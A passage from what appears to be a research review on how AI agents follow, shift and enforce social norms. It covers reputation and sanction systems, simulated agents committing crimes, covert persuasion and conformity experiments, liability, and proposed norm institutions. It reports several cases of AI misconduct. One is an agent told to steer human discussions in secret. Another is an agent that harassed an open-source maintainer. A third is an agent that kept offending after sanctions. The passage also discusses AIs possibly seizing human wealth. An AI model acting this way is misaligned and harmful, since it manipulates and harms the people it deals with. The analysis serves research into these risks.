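| Reports that passed | Reports that failed | Reputation, simple version | Reputation, escalating version (k = 3) |
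|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The last two rows show a drawback that takes more than 15 rounds to appear. An honest reporter that is wrong 5% of the time does well at first, but its mistakes eventually ruin its reputation. A community that used this system for years would have to let old mistakes expire.

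Ye and Steinhardt scored each system on how well it removed agents that broke the rules while keeping those that complied. A score of 1 is no better than chance. These are the scores with the agents trained on harmful material:

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
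| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The researchers tested four kinds of bad agent in each of three environments. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77. Removing false reporters worked best against agents with explicit orders to abuse the system, because those agents lied so often. A community that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it will face should prefer the escalating version.

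These scores measure which agents a system removes, not whether the threat of removal makes any of them behave better. Removal is useful against indifferent agents because it can work without teaching them anything. But it has to be permanent, as it was in these simulations. With k set to 3, a single false report cuts a new agent's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and a new account would restore it at once. The design also assumes that the model checking the reports is hard to fool, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test that model against a sophisticated attacker.

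### An agent that carried on

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, looked at what agents did after a sanction. They simulated a town of ten agents that could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost "influence", which determined its wages.

In the ten runs where agents could file reports from anywhere, they committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and kept offending despite receiving 54 of the sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

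This evidence against deterrence is weaker than it first appears. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as a penalty. All the agents used the same Grok model. The researchers were also testing their own product, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

Offenders could also expect to gain more influence from crime than they lost. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even when a valid report always led to a sanction, the expected loss was about 69 points. An agent that calculated perfectly would therefore have kept offending too. To distinguish such an agent from one that ignores sanctions, the researchers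 would have to raise the reporting rate above 38%, where intimidation starts to lose points on average.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. They committed 28 crimes when reports often failed for lack of proof, and 11 when proof was certain. However, the numbers are small, and in the second case the agents could also read in their instructions that proof was certain. Anchor's behaviour fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that an agent does what a character like its own would do. If that theory is right, rewriting Anchor's profile would have changed its behaviour more than any number of sanctions.

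### Could a developer build in guilt?

A developer might also make an agent punish itself. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, studied whether self-punishing agents could survive among agents that don't punish themselves. Their agents are very simple programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Guilt here means only that an agent that has acted selfishly gives up points until it cooperates again.

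The study compares two forms of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt penalises itself whenever it has acted selfishly. An agent with social guilt first checks whether its partner does the same, and penalises itself only if so. Checking takes extra effort but protects the agent from partners who would take advantage of it.

According to Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, each simulation had 900 players using six strategies, and players tended to copy neighbours with higher scores. In many of the simulations, especially when guilt carried a small penalty and agents played only with their neighbours, a strategy with social guilt took over and most interactions became cooperative. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* reports that only social guilt spread when any agent could meet any other. Both social and non-social guilt could survive when agents played with neighbours, because guilt-prone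 agents formed clusters and protected one another from exploiters.

The model shows that a self-imposed penalty need not be a losing strategy. It also suggests that a developer who gives one agent a conscience should worry about the other agents around it. If an agent stops submitting patches for a month after each mistake, its user may switch to a competitor's agent that doesn't. Users would then act like the players in the simulation, who copied whoever scored best.

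The simulations started with some guilt-prone agents, so they can't show how guilt would first arise or how to give it to a language model. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has studied the evolution of guilt, told Science News that such work explores what is possible and that no single simulation supports strong conclusions. She also doubts that anyone could verify an AI's guilt. In the model, agents always lose points when they feel guilty, but with a chatbot, she said, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". MJ Rathbun, for example, apologised to matplotlib's maintainer but left its attack on him online.

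### Would selfish agents defend the rules anyway?

Selfish agents might want rules for their own protection. Barnett (2024) argues in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* that AIs don't have to share people's values to live peacefully with them. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If AIs can own property and make contracts, buying what they want would be less dangerous for them than trying to seize power.

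Barnett adds that AIs will "get old" too, because better models will make them obsolete. Each AI will be weak one day, so it has a reason to oppose a norm that lets the strong take the property of the weak. A norm against taking property would also protect people, who would by then be living off their investments and state benefits. A reader objected that any single agent could still steal and leave others to uphold the norm. Barnett replied that laws against theft would deal with individual thieves. His argument about getting old concerns a decision by AIs as a group to take everything from people.

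Byrnes, who developed the idea of Approval Reward, disagrees. In a section of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that grew out of an exchange with Barnett, he argues that laws are not enough on their own. People have to count the votes, collect the taxes and guard the weapons, and others have to watch them. He thinks this works because about 99% of people want to follow norms and see others follow them, regardless of what they gain, and can find and remove most of the rest. As evidence, he points out that a good constitution doesn't quickly turn a corrupt, low-trust society into one like Switzerland.

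Suppose a software project accepts a patch only if two reviewers approve it. If 1% of reviewers would approve malicious code for a bribe, and the project picks two at random, the chance that both would do so is 1 in 10,000. If half would, the chance is 1 in 4. The rule therefore protects the project only when most reviewers are honest. The risk would be higher if both reviewers were copies of one AI model, because a bribe that worked on one would probably work on the other.

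Byrnes expects that powerful future AIs won't want to keep norms unless developers build in that desire. As these AIs grow in number and influence, human institutions would lose the people who make them work. His prediction is about AIs that learn mainly from rewards, not about language models. He gives no source for his 99% figure, and many people probably obey rules partly because of audits and fines, but his main point doesn't depend on the exact number. Barnett relies on law enforcement to answer the objection about individual thieves, so he needs to explain why selfish enforcers would do their job.

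It is also unclear whether selfish AIs would defend a rule against taking property from anyone who has become weak, or a narrower rule against taking it from obsolete AIs. The narrower rule would protect the AIs equally well but would not protect people. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, members of an elite who can deter cheating by themselves don't need rules that protect a peasant. Barnett expects AIs to inherit human norms and legal traditions, which would make taking people's wealth unpopular among them. That may be true, but an AI that held back for this reason would not be purely selfish.

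### Punishing the principal instead

Most of these difficulties shrink if the sanction falls on a person or company with a name, a memory and money to lose. Kolt considers when the law should hold the company that developed an agent, the business that made it available or the person who used it liable for the harm it does. Kolt suggests choosing among them based on who could best have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

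The law of agency offers some guidance on when a principal should be liable, although Kolt uses it as a source of principles and doesn't claim that it already applies to AI. Agency law holds principals responsible for wrongs they authorised or later approved, and for harm caused by their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. The second rule would suit an operator who lets an agent publish whatever it chooses, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

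A badly designed liability rule could encourage the wrong behaviour. If liability depended on how closely someone controlled an agent, operators could escape it by supervising their agents less. If specialised agents had to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, large AI companies might stop making them and leave the work to firms with fewer resources. The law also usually limits liability to harm that a principal could have foreseen. Agents are hard to predict, so this limit could excuse many principals.

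Liability works only if someone can find the principal. Hu and colleagues describe this becoming harder in three stages. At first, an agent has an identifiable operator. Then agents start delegating work to other agents, and the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened. Finally, some agents have no principal who can answer for them, because the operator abandoned them while they were still running or because they earn enough to pay for their own computing. Somebody started each of these agents, but that person may be anonymous or no longer around.

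Even an identifiable principal is liable only for what the law counts as harm, and most breaches of social norms fall well short of that. No court will award damages for a reminder sent too early or a patch that took a task meant for beginners. A project can use informal sanctions, such as blocking the user along with the agent. This should work on a regular contributor who values her place in the project, but it will have little effect on someone who needs one bug fixed and never plans to return.

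Sometimes no individual user has done anything worth punishing. If 300 agents built on the same model each send one polite reminder, as in the earlier example, the maintainer loses two and a half hours, but each user is responsible for only 30 seconds. The developer could probably solve the problem with one change to the model's training, but a volunteer maintainer cannot sanction the developer.

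## How do AI agents change the norms of the groups they join?

AI agents can change a group's norms by taking part, because people learn what is normal from what other members do. In one experiment, people in a group of mostly agents adopted the agents' way of describing a picture, but liked the result less than people in groups with few agents did. In another, a single agent whose behaviour nobody could pick out made no detectable difference. Both experiments were short, so they are better evidence of how this influence begins than of whether it lasts.

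### Why influence runs both ways

Because people's willingness to follow a social norm depends, in Bicchieri's account, on what they expect of others, newcomers who behave differently can weaken a norm among people who were happily following it. Take a software project where 20 contributors review one another's patches, each on condition that at least half of the others do. If 25 agents join and never review, each contributor sees only 19 of 44 others reviewing, or 43%, and stops. Removing the agents wouldn't bring the norm back, because by then nobody is reviewing. Agents that reviewed reliably would have the opposite effect, and could keep the norm going after some of the people had lost interest. (Agents that never objected to breaches might also weaken the belief that anybody minds.)

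All this depends on whether contributors count agents among "the others". If they don't, each still sees 19 of 19 people reviewing, and nothing changes. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found that people hold models to somewhat different norms, so contributors may not fully count agents. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on mixed groups, suggests that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. A contributor with this attitude would accept an agent's reviews but not review its patches.

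Agents can also change norms by provoking a reaction, even when no one imitates them. Matplotlib adopted its human-in-the-loop rule in response to machine-written patches, but the rule also applies to people who write their own code.

### Agents in a group of 24

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether people adopt agents' habits when nobody tells them to. Each group had 24 members, some people and the rest agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open Chinese model. Everyone saw the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the platform paired members at random, and both partners described the figure in one English sentence without seeing what the other wrote. Each then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more for higher scores.

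The researchers told people that their group might include AI agents, but not how many. To measure agreement, they used software to turn each description from the last round into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the similarity of every pair. A value of 1 would mean that all the descriptions matched. They also measured how far people had moved towards the agents' initial descriptions, and how far agents had moved towards the people's.

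| Agents in the group | Agreement in the last round | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

The groups with three agents and those with 18 agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of descriptions. Members of the groups with three agents mostly compared the figure to something familiar, often using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In the groups with 18, they listed shapes, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description relied on real-world comparisons, the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

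Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity and consistency. Because the agents all ran on one model, their descriptions started out much more alike than people's and changed less from round to round. If eight agents all list triangles while sixteen people see a rabbit, a dancer, a bird and so on, the agents are the largest bloc despite being only a third of the group. When the researchers told the eight agents to keep to their own wording, agreement fell by another 10%. When they replaced the agents' model with a smaller one that couldn't describe the figure consistently, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

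Persuasion alone does not explain why people went along with the agents. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with three. People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, and more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was saying. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance towards AI disappeared or even reversed, but that group included only six people. Those six also had a financial reason to go along, because each met an agent in about 78% of rounds and earned more by matching it.

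The study's main weakness is that, judging by the number of participants, it appears to have tested only one group for each share of agents. The statistical tests treat group members as independent data points, even though they influenced one another for 40 rounds. A second group of eight agents and sixteen people might have settled on the rabbit. The participants also came from Chinese universities and were probably writing in a second language, which may have made them more willing to borrow an agent's fluent English.

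Another experiment suggests how much chance can affect results. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), neighbours in a grid of 25 positions spent eight rounds passing each other statements about whether red meat causes disease. The variance of final opinions was 0.45 in a network of people only and 0.20 in one where half the participants were agents. The mixed network therefore agreed more than the human one, whereas the half-and-half group in the tangram game agreed less. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran an all-agent network 21 times, and their figures imply that its results had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is more than the difference between the other two networks. Neither experiment can establish what share of agents increases or reduces agreement.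 The finding that a bloc of similar, steady agents pulls people towards it is better supported, because it has a plausible mechanism and people moved further than the agents in three separate groups.

### Courtesy towards an agent

An agent may also gain influence because people are polite to it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners hold video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. The pairs played school consultants and discussed questions such as how to divide limited space in a school on Mars. The researchers secretly gave the agent a preference, such as prioritizing cultural and creative spaces in the Mars school, and instructed it to steer the discussion subtly.

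Each pair tried three arrangements. In one, the agent sat at the virtual table and could speak during pauses. In another, it waited at the edge until someone invited it in. In the last, it was in a private room that each person could visit alone.

When the agent was at the table, people usually let it speak once they had finished their own point, even though they could have ignored it. One participant said they were "just kinda following normal coworker norms". Pairs also asked for its opinion when they had agreed with each other and when the conversation paused. Each invitation gave it another chance to push its preference. When it was waiting at the edge, most pairs soon invited it in, often because they were curious about its raised hand, and let it stay at the table for the rest of the discussion.

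Participants admitted that they contradicted the agent more politely than they would have in private, partly because their partner was watching. "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans," one explained. The norm against brushing a colleague aside therefore protected the agent, whether or not anyone believed it minded. Similarly, a software maintainer might answer an agent's long, pointless comment because other contributors will read the thread.

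However, the pairs were courteous to the agent only up to a point. They disagreed with it openly, and at the table they often ignored its objections once they had reached a decision. They also protected each other. When the agent kept siding with one participant, that person worried that their partner would feel crowded out and began supporting the partner's ideas.

People were less critical in the private rooms. One participant suggested cooking as a way for students to bond. The agent praised the idea and added that students could trace a spice's journey around the world, which suited its hidden preference for teaching about global systems. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences, but after visiting the agent separately, both came back talking about trade. They seem to have taken its suggestions as support for their own ideas.

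The study shows that courtesy gave the agent more openings, but not that the openings changed more decisions. People's ratings of how much the agent had influenced the outcome did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Such ratings are a poor test, though, because people can't report influence they didn't notice.

### When nobody can tell which member is the agent

The agents in these experiments communicated with the other members. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which members see only what the group does in total. The researchers put 236 people into groups of three, each with a simple computer program as the fourth member. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally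 among the four. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 150 tokens. But a player gets back only 0.375 of each token she gives, so each does better by giving nothing.

The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers told some groups that it was an AI and others that it was a person. Neither the label nor the program's strategy detectably changed what people gave. Any effect of the label was probably smaller than five tokens. People also reported nearly the same expectations under both labels. They thought others were giving about 41 tokens, which was correct, and that others expected about 46.

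This is evidence against the idea that a norm starts to collapse as soon as people learn that a machine has joined. However, people could not see who had given what, and the presence of two human members partly hid what the program did. A project where every patch and comment carries a name is very different. Disclosure can also matter more when two players face each other directly. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partner knew they were bots.

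### Conventions among agents

As agents begin to interact mostly with one another, they may also develop norms that no person chose. On Moltbook, for example, agents gradually took up token trading as a group, though *MoltNet* could not separate the agents' choices from those of their operators. Simulations avoid this problem because they have no operators.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five turns and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested and more slowly for the fourth.

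The groups also favoured some letters over others, even when single agents had no such preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, a new agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time. The bias appeared after failures, so testing only new agents would have missed it. An agent that had tried each letter once without success switched from Q to M 85% of the time, but from M to Q only 45% of the time. By the third turn agents chose M 56% of the time, and from then on each success with M made the next more likely.

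The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough. Among the models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Predicting how easily a group of agents will abandon a convention would therefore require testing the specific model with the specific convention.

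### Settling on a view the agents would not choose

Agents can pull one another away from a view they favour, as well as towards an arbitrary choice such as a letter. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 copies of one model choosing between two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one copy at random, showed it the other 49 copies' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copy had no memory of earlier steps, didn't see its own previous opinion and got no reward for agreeing.

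The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the number of agents holding opinion A minus the number holding B, divided by the total. If everyone holds A, m is 1, and if everyone holds B, it is −1. They found that the chance of an agent choosing A closely follows

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures how much it leans towards A when the others are evenly divided. The same equation describes how the atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

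For example, let β be 2 and h be 0.2. When the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with B, an agent chooses A about 8% of the time, and roughly 47 agents tend to stay with B. If h were 0.3, an agent would choose A 77% of the time in an evenly divided group, and the group would return to A from the same starting point. The change is abrupt because, when β is 2, a majority for B can sustain itself only if h is below about 0.27.

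De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, a group of agents could get stuck on the opinion it didn't lean towards in more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model. Gemma's agents favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification when they started evenly split, but stayed with biological sex classification if enough of them started there. They always returned to renewable energy, however many had started with fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck even on the gender question.

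Agents that joined a group only temporarily could also have a lasting effect on its opinions. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them. The original 50 still held the outsiders' opinion afterward. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The researchers call the stuck groups "misaligned", but this means only that the group settled on the opinion it leaned against. Some of the opinion pairs were harmless, such as cats and dogs, and on others the leaning itself may be objectionable. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, without supporting arguments, and had to answer with one of the two. Reasons and evidence might make them less conformist, or might make the majority more persuasive. Still, a project that used several agents to judge whether a patch broke its rules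 would be wise to collect every agent's verdict before showing any of them the others'.

### Agents as judges of who deserves help

People often help strangers who have helped others, and refuse those who haven't. This *indirect reciprocity* supports cooperation as long as people broadly agree about who is in good standing. People increasingly ask language models for advice on these decisions, so a model's judgements could affect whom they help.

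The hard cases concern people in bad standing. If a contributor never reviews anybody's patches and someone refuses to review his, has she done something wrong, or is she right to refuse? Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, put 43,200 versions of such questions to 21 models. Nearly all agreed that helping someone in good standing is good and refusing to is bad. They disagreed about people in bad standing, where researchers distinguish four main rules:

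| Rule | Verdict on helping someone in bad standing | Verdict on refusing them | How often people help, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 people who copy the most successful strategy and share one opinion of each person. The benefit of receiving help is five times the loss from giving it. Shunning works badly because anyone who meets someone in bad standing ends up in bad standing too, whatever they do. Most of the models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, which would produce helping rates of about 50% to 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging.

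The ranking changes when people hold private opinions. Suppose Ann thinks well of Carl, Ben doesn't, and Dana refuses to help Carl. Under Stern Judging, Ann now thinks badly of Dana and Ben thinks well of her, so they disagree about Dana as well as Carl. These disagreements spread until almost nobody helps. Under Image Score, Ann and Ben both think badly of Dana, and people still help each other a moderate amount. A model's rule could therefore work well on a platform with one shared reputation system but badly where everyone consults their own assistant.

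Instructions changed the models' verdicts, sometimes unhelpfully. When the researchers told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards Image Score, the safer rule for private opinions but only the third best for shared ones. The researchers also asked models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did, a method called universalisation that Levine has studied. The effects differed between models, and one small Llama model responded by judging everybody bad, including people who had helped someone in good standing.

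Agents might also help people agree. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds an agent with a fixed strategy to a simulated population with private opinions. People in the model judge the agent only by whether it helps, not by whom it helps. That probably makes it easier for them to agree about the agent, and therefore about whether somebody was right to refuse to help it. Even a small share of encounters with the agent increased cooperation under most of the rules tested.

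Neither model involved real people. Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same language model and fully adopts its assessment. Someone who has worked with a contributor for years will probably trust that experience over an assistant's assessment, so the effect should be largest among strangers.

### From a short experiment to a lasting community

| Study | Real people | How long they took part |
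|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 127 | 40 rounds of describing one picture |
| Johnson and colleagues | 36 | Three discussions in about two hours |
| Mutzner and colleagues | 236 | About 17 minutes |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 300 | One turn each |
| Ashery and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues | None | – |
| Pires and colleagues, Pires and Santos | None | – |

The simulations can't answer the questions that the short human experiments leave open. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared groups of models with people who had played the same cooperation game. The models reproduced the group's early fall in cooperation and its later stability, but individual agents responded to their neighbours differently from people. A simulation that matches a human group now could therefore stop matching it when conditions change. *In Search of Machine Normativity*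 (2026) adds that experimenters usually decide what is at stake for the agents. Ashery's agents coordinated in a game that gave them points for coordinating, so the result doesn't show what agents would treat as important in a group without a score. This objection applies less to the conformity study, whose agents followed the majority without any reward.

The descriptions in the tangram game also differ greatly from most social norms. They were conventions in Bicchieri's sense, because each player gained by matching the others and nobody was tempted to cheat. People may adopt an agent's vocabulary much more readily than its habit of skipping reviews, particularly if their colleagues still disapprove of skipping them. But skipping reviews saves effort, so people might welcome the agent's example as an excuse.

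A lasting community can also respond in ways that participants in an experiment can't. It can limit the number of agents, require them to identify themselves, or expel them, as matplotlib and Wikipedia did. When deciding whether it needs such limits, it should consider the agents' share of visible activity as well as their number. Three agents that write half the comments in a project of 50 people may influence a newcomer's idea of normal behaviour out of proportion to their number. The newcomer, who may be another agent, will probably also learn from the project's archive, which keeps agents' comments after the agents have gone.

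Researchers could test for lasting effects by removing the agents partway through an experiment and replacing some of the people. Yasseri and colleagues describe a study that did part of this. It gave pairs of people driving remote-controlled vehicles automated help with braking or steering, then switched the help off and observed how they gave way to each other. If a group in the tangram game kept listing triangles after its agents left, and taught new members to do the same, the agents' habit would have become the group's own convention.

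## Who decides which norms an agent follows, and should agents enforce them?

An AI agent's developer, its principal, the group it joins and the state can all set rules for it, and these rules sometimes conflict. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want communities to create institutions that agents can consult about what is acceptable. They also want agents to help enforce what these institutions decide, for example by refusing to deal with companies that defy the courts. Such agents could help sustain good norms, but they would support unjust norms just as readily unless something else restrained them.

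### When the principal, the group and the law disagree

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer tells it to consider price, quality and reliability. There may be thousands of suppliers, so people can't check most of the agent's decisions. One supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills, and wants to be paid before it delivers the current order.

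The court has ruled for the supplier, but the agent's instructions don't mention old debts, and the retailer might gain by delaying payment. An agent that considered only the consequences for the retailer would pay a supplier the retailer depended on and put off one that depended on the retailer. If many agents did this, court judgments would be of little use to the people who most need them.

The law gives less guidance in another scenario, where a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier. The official may be acting because the supplier opposed their re-election, or because of alleged unfair labour practices. A retailer can usually choose its suppliers freely, and the official's goodwill could be valuable, so the agent might see no reason to refuse. Many people would still object to a business helping an official punish an opponent. They might approve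 of dropping a supplier that mistreats its workers, but the agent would need to know whether a court had found mistreatment or the official had only alleged it.

Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler conflict, between an agent's owner and the people it meets. Someone might set up a personal assistant to use racist slurs in private. Once the assistant talks to other people, they argue, the group's norms determine what is appropriate, whatever its owner has programmed. By the same reasoning, a user's instruction to fix a bug doesn't entitle an agent to ignore a project's rule against machine-written patches.

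The project can't make the agent work for it either, but the agent can often respect both sides by holding back. It could tell its user that the project refuses machine-written patches, and offer to help write a bug report instead. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell include something like this among the abilities a competent agent needs. They say it should be able to warn its principal how others are likely to react, and to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental breach. Holding back doesn't resolve the case of the unpaid judgment, though, because the supplier's complaint is that the retailer hasn't paid.

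### Institutions that an agent could consult

People who are unsure what a community accepts can ask a colleague, follow the news or consult a lawyer. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think that agents need equivalents that work at the speed agents do, and that some could develop from existing systems.

| Existing system | What it does now | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities | Confirm the identity of websites, and withdraw certificates after security breaches | Certify that an agent has certain abilities or meets a standard of behaviour |
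| Reputation networks | Collect ratings of sellers and gig workers | Connect an agent's identity to its conduct over time |
| Registries of illegal images | Let platforms recognise known child abuse material by a digital fingerprint | Let agents recognise other forbidden material, such as lessons that a school's parents and teachers have rejected |

They would add registries of the agents themselves, which could record each agent's identity, how its developer trained it and how well it has complied with the rules.

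Because an operator can change an agent after certification, the proposal includes a check, at the moment of use, that the agent still matches its certificate. Two agents could exchange such proofs before doing business. Today's certificate systems can't do this because they were built to confirm identity, not behaviour. Fingerprints can be used to identify a picture that someone has already classified, but not to judge whether a reminder after five days is pestering.

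For questions like that, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose a new kind of classification institution, the Model Specification Institution, or MSI. It would work roughly as follows:

1. **Members.** A community selects people through a procedure that it has chosen democratically, much as the law governs the selection of judges and juries. They might form a citizens' assembly, an expert panel, an oversight board or an online jury. AI developers have no say in who sits on it, unlike in current projects where companies gather the public's views for training.
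2. **Document.** The members write a model specification document that sets out the community's standards, and revise it as those standards change.
3. **Training material.** The MSI publishes examples of behaviour that meets the standards, along with a reward model, a program that scores behaviour. Developers can use both to train agents.
4. **Answers on demand.** An agent that is unsure what to do sends a question over the internet. A human jury answers it, or a model predicts what such a jury would decide. Juries keep hearing some real cases so that the predictions stay accurate.

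In the case of the angry official, a retailers' trade association could set up an MSI and write in its document that members' agents should resist political pressure when they choose suppliers. An agent could infer from that general rule that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing the official's re-election. It might still need examples, or an answer from a jury, to decide about the alleged labour practices. Joining would be voluntary. A retailer might join to win business from people who trust the association's standards, or to spend less on supervising its agents.

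A state could run an MSI for matters that it doesn't leave to individual choice. Agents could ask the MSI whether a court judgment is valid, and the law could require them to respect the answer. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell compare this to the law that forbids banks from serving customers engaged in crime.

### What MSIs would cost, and whom they would leave out

Human juries would be slow. Suppose agents send an MSI 1,000 difficult questions a day, and a jury of 12 spends ten minutes on each. The jurors would need 2,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 250 people. If a model answers the questions and juries review only 1% of them, the jurors' work falls to 20 hours a day. But a model that is wrong 5% of the time would give 50 wrong answers a day, and the juries would find one of them every two days on average.

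An MSI also has to decide whether to ask its jurors to apply the community's rules or to state their own preferences. Leibo and colleagues point out that real jurors apply the law whether or not they like it, whereas most "jury" methods in AI research collect people's preferences and combine them. The two approaches would give opposite verdicts on a rule that members enforce but privately dislike.

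Powerful members could take control of an MSI. In the retail example, suppliers have as much at stake as retailers, but a retailers' association has little reason to give them seats. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell answer this concern with Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which a classification institution depends on ordinary members to punish violations, so it has to stay open and neutral or lose their support. This check would weaken if agents did much of the punishing. A person who thinks an institution has become unfair can stop enforcing its verdicts, but an agent whose developer trained it to follow those verdicts would keep enforcing them.

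Keeping an MSI up to date means balancing speed against safety. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and some of them coordinated to teach it to write offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn new norms continuously but delay acting on them until they have passed tests. An MSI that took three months to approve a change would be hard for pranksters to manipulate, but its agents would follow an outdated rule for three months whenever a norm genuinely changed.

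Small communities are the most likely to miss out. A project with three volunteer maintainers can't assemble a jury, and its members may never have discussed most of its norms. A larger body could answer on its behalf, but might misjudge it. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which software gave drag queens' posts high scores for toxicity because the posts contained words that are insults elsewhere but playful among drag queens.

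Leibo and colleagues would prefer a decentralised system. A company would provide a basic model with fundamental safeguards, and each community would adapt its own copy by correcting the model or by correcting one another where the model can observe it. Members would be tempted to leave this work to others, because everyone benefits from a well-taught model whether or not they helped to teach it. They think this problem is smaller than it looks, since people who take the trouble to correct others show that they are committed to the group.

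This system suits an agent that belongs to a community, such as a forum's moderation bot, better than one that arrives from outside, as MJ Rathbun did at matplotlib, because a visiting agent has learned somebody else's norms. The community's own model could answer visitors' questions, which would give a small project some of the benefits of an MSI without a jury. Its answers would be only as good as the corrections it had received.

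### Should agents punish?

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that if agents complied with norms without helping to enforce them, people would gradually lose their reasons to comply. Much of the pressure to obey the law comes from customers, colleagues and business partners who avoid those who break it. As agents take over these roles, that pressure falls unless the agents avoid lawbreakers too.

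Suppose a company would save $10,000 by ignoring a court order, but 30 of its 50 customers would leave if it did. Each customer is worth $500 in profit, so the company would lose $15,000, and it obeys. Now suppose half of all its customers, including half of those 30, hand their purchasing to agents that care only about price and quality. Only 15 customers would then leave, costing the company $7,500, so it would do better to ignore the order. In this example, the deterrent fails once indifferent agents handle more than a third of the purchasing, even though nobody has weakened the law or decided that court orders don't matter.

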